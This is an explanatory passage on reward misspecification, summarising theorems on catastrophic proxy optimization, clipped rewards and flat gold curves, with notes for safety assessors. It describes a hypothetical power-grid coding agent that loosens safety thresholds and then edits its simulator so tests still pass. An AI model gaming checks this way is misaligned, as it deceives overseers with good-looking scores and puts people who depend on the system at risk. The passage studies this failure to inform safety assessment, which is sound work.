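Marklund and colleagues consider worlds where the primordial value is near 0 and the contemporary value is well above it. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two. Optimizing a misspecified proxy can therefore be catastrophic at a reward of 0, which is the middle of the scale and far from −1. An agent that deliberately minimized true reward would typically do much worse.

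Their Theorem 1 gives the least information that a proxy must contain about the true reward to stay above the threshold V:

information ≥ (1/p) · KL(V ‖ q).

Here q is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the reward underlying it, and KL(V ‖ q) is the KL divergence between two yes/no variables with probabilities V and q. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these chances.

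In an invented case with V = 0.5 and q = 0.01, the divergence is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A preference label provides at most one bit, so training would require at least 2.3 billion comparisons. Aouad and colleagues' largest training set had 300,000. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far higher, because describing even one outcome of a coding agent's work might take terabytes.

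They describe a coding agent that maintains the software of a power grid. Its proxy counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then changes the simulator so the code still passes. Both measures look good, but the grid is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout. A gold model given only the outage reports and test results would give this agent a high score.

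The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so information about one outcome is useless for judging another. This describes trained reward models poorly, because their purpose is to generalize from labeled answers to new ones. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which groups of similar outcomes share a reward. They argue that the requirement would still be enormous, because a group may be as hard to bring about as a single outcome, but this version still allows no generalization between groups. They also assume that the objective stays fixed, and leave open what happens when a system stops learning before deployment, as language models usually do.

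Weak optimization can still help in their model. They limit the agent by exponential tilting with strength λ, starting from the best uninformed policies. If some of these policies turn out better than others, some proxy and some λ above zero will raise true reward above the contemporary value, however little information the proxy contains. Together with Theorem 1, this means true reward can rise and then fall as λ grows, as it does on a gold curve, even though the scale has a minimum.

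In this model, an agent must be competent to cause a catastrophe, and one that acts at random does little damage. A language model that has collapsed into repeated phrases has lost most of its competence. By this reasoning, a gold curve that flattens once the model produces gibberish is less worrying than one that declines slightly while the model remains capable.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) also use a bounded scale, with human value between 0 and 1 in two of their three settings. They call a proxy catastrophic if fully optimizing it always brings human value to its lowest possible level. They prove that in a finite world where no state is perfect, allowing the proxy to be wrong about a single state is enough for a catastrophic proxy to exist. Their example is a railway junction with two switches. People value three of the four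 switch combinations at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. If a proxy has the right values for the first three but gives the crash a value of 1, optimizing it leads to the crash.

In a continuous world, a proxy can match human values almost everywhere and still have a narrow spike at the worst state, so no accuracy requirement short of perfection rules out catastrophic proxies. The degenerate mode in the earlier two-mode model is such a spike.

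A proxy can also fail if it includes everything people value but weighs those things differently than people do. An agent that runs a restaurant may care about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The agent at least ends at a state where no attribute can improve without another getting worse, so the result can be no worse than the worst such state.

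Cross and colleagues concede that their proofs show only that catastrophic proxies exist and don't establish how likely they are. They describe the spike as unnatural and expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if the accuracy requirement is strict. To estimate the risk, they would need a probability distribution over the proxies that training produces, which they don't have. Assuming that training favors simple functions wouldn't be enough, because the result depends on how one measures simplicity. Their theorems show that a high accuracy score can't rule out the worst outcome on a bounded scale, but give no reason to expect that outcome from a typical reward model.

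### When a bounded scale is accurate

Some outcomes are bounded. If a model answers a practice math problem and nobody uses the result, the answer is either right or wrong, so pass/fail scoring leaves little out. Neth also notes that unbounded utilities cause problems in decisions under uncertainty, so a floor on utility may be reasonable in theory.

Kwa and colleagues mention Atari games as a case where reshaping the reward does no harm. Researchers who train agents on these games clip each change in the score to between −1 and 1. Limiting the reward also prevents the failure their theorems describe, in which rare, enormous proxy errors dominate the average.

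Their counterexample is an agent that trades stocks. Its reward should be its profit, but financial returns are heavy-tailed, so rare gains and losses can be enormous. If the reward is clipped, the agent has no reason to consider the full size of those gains and losses.

Suppose trading strategy A earns 1 on 99.9% of days and loses 2,000 on the others, while strategy B earns 0.5 every day. A loses about 1.0 per day on average. If an evaluator clips each day's result to between −5 and 5, A appears to earn 0.99 per day, more than B. A trader using A can still lose 2,000 in a day even though the clipped score never goes below −5.

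### What a flat gold curve tells a safety assessor

A flat gold curve shows that more optimization no longer changes the average gold score. If the answers have also stopped changing, the policy has probably settled, and further training against the same proxy should do little more damage of the kind the gold model measures. That kind of damage may be most of what matters for a model that summarizes posts for people who can easily check the summaries.

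For other uses, the gold score leaves out too much. An attribute that the gold model ignores can keep getting worse while the score stays the same. Two agents can also have identical gold curves that flatten at −3 even though their worst cases are very different, for example if one writes drafts for a person to approve and the other can send payments.

Limiting the harm requires lower bounds on the things the proxy omits, and developers can set some of these through how they deploy the system. A $500 spending limit keeps the agent from reducing an account balance by more than that amount, and read-only access protects the contents of a database. In the table above, raising the lower bound on y from 0 to 3 turned a loss into a gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose keeping omitted attributes at their starting values, but acknowledge that this is difficult when there are many of them and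 nobody has a complete list. Such limits work only if the agent can't get around them.

The policy at the flat end of a gold curve is usually one that nobody would knowingly release. Developers are more likely to release a checkpoint near the curve's peak, where the model is capable and its answers are convincing. An assessor should therefore test that checkpoint for harmful advice, manipulation and dangerous actions, even if the gold curve has a well-established floor.
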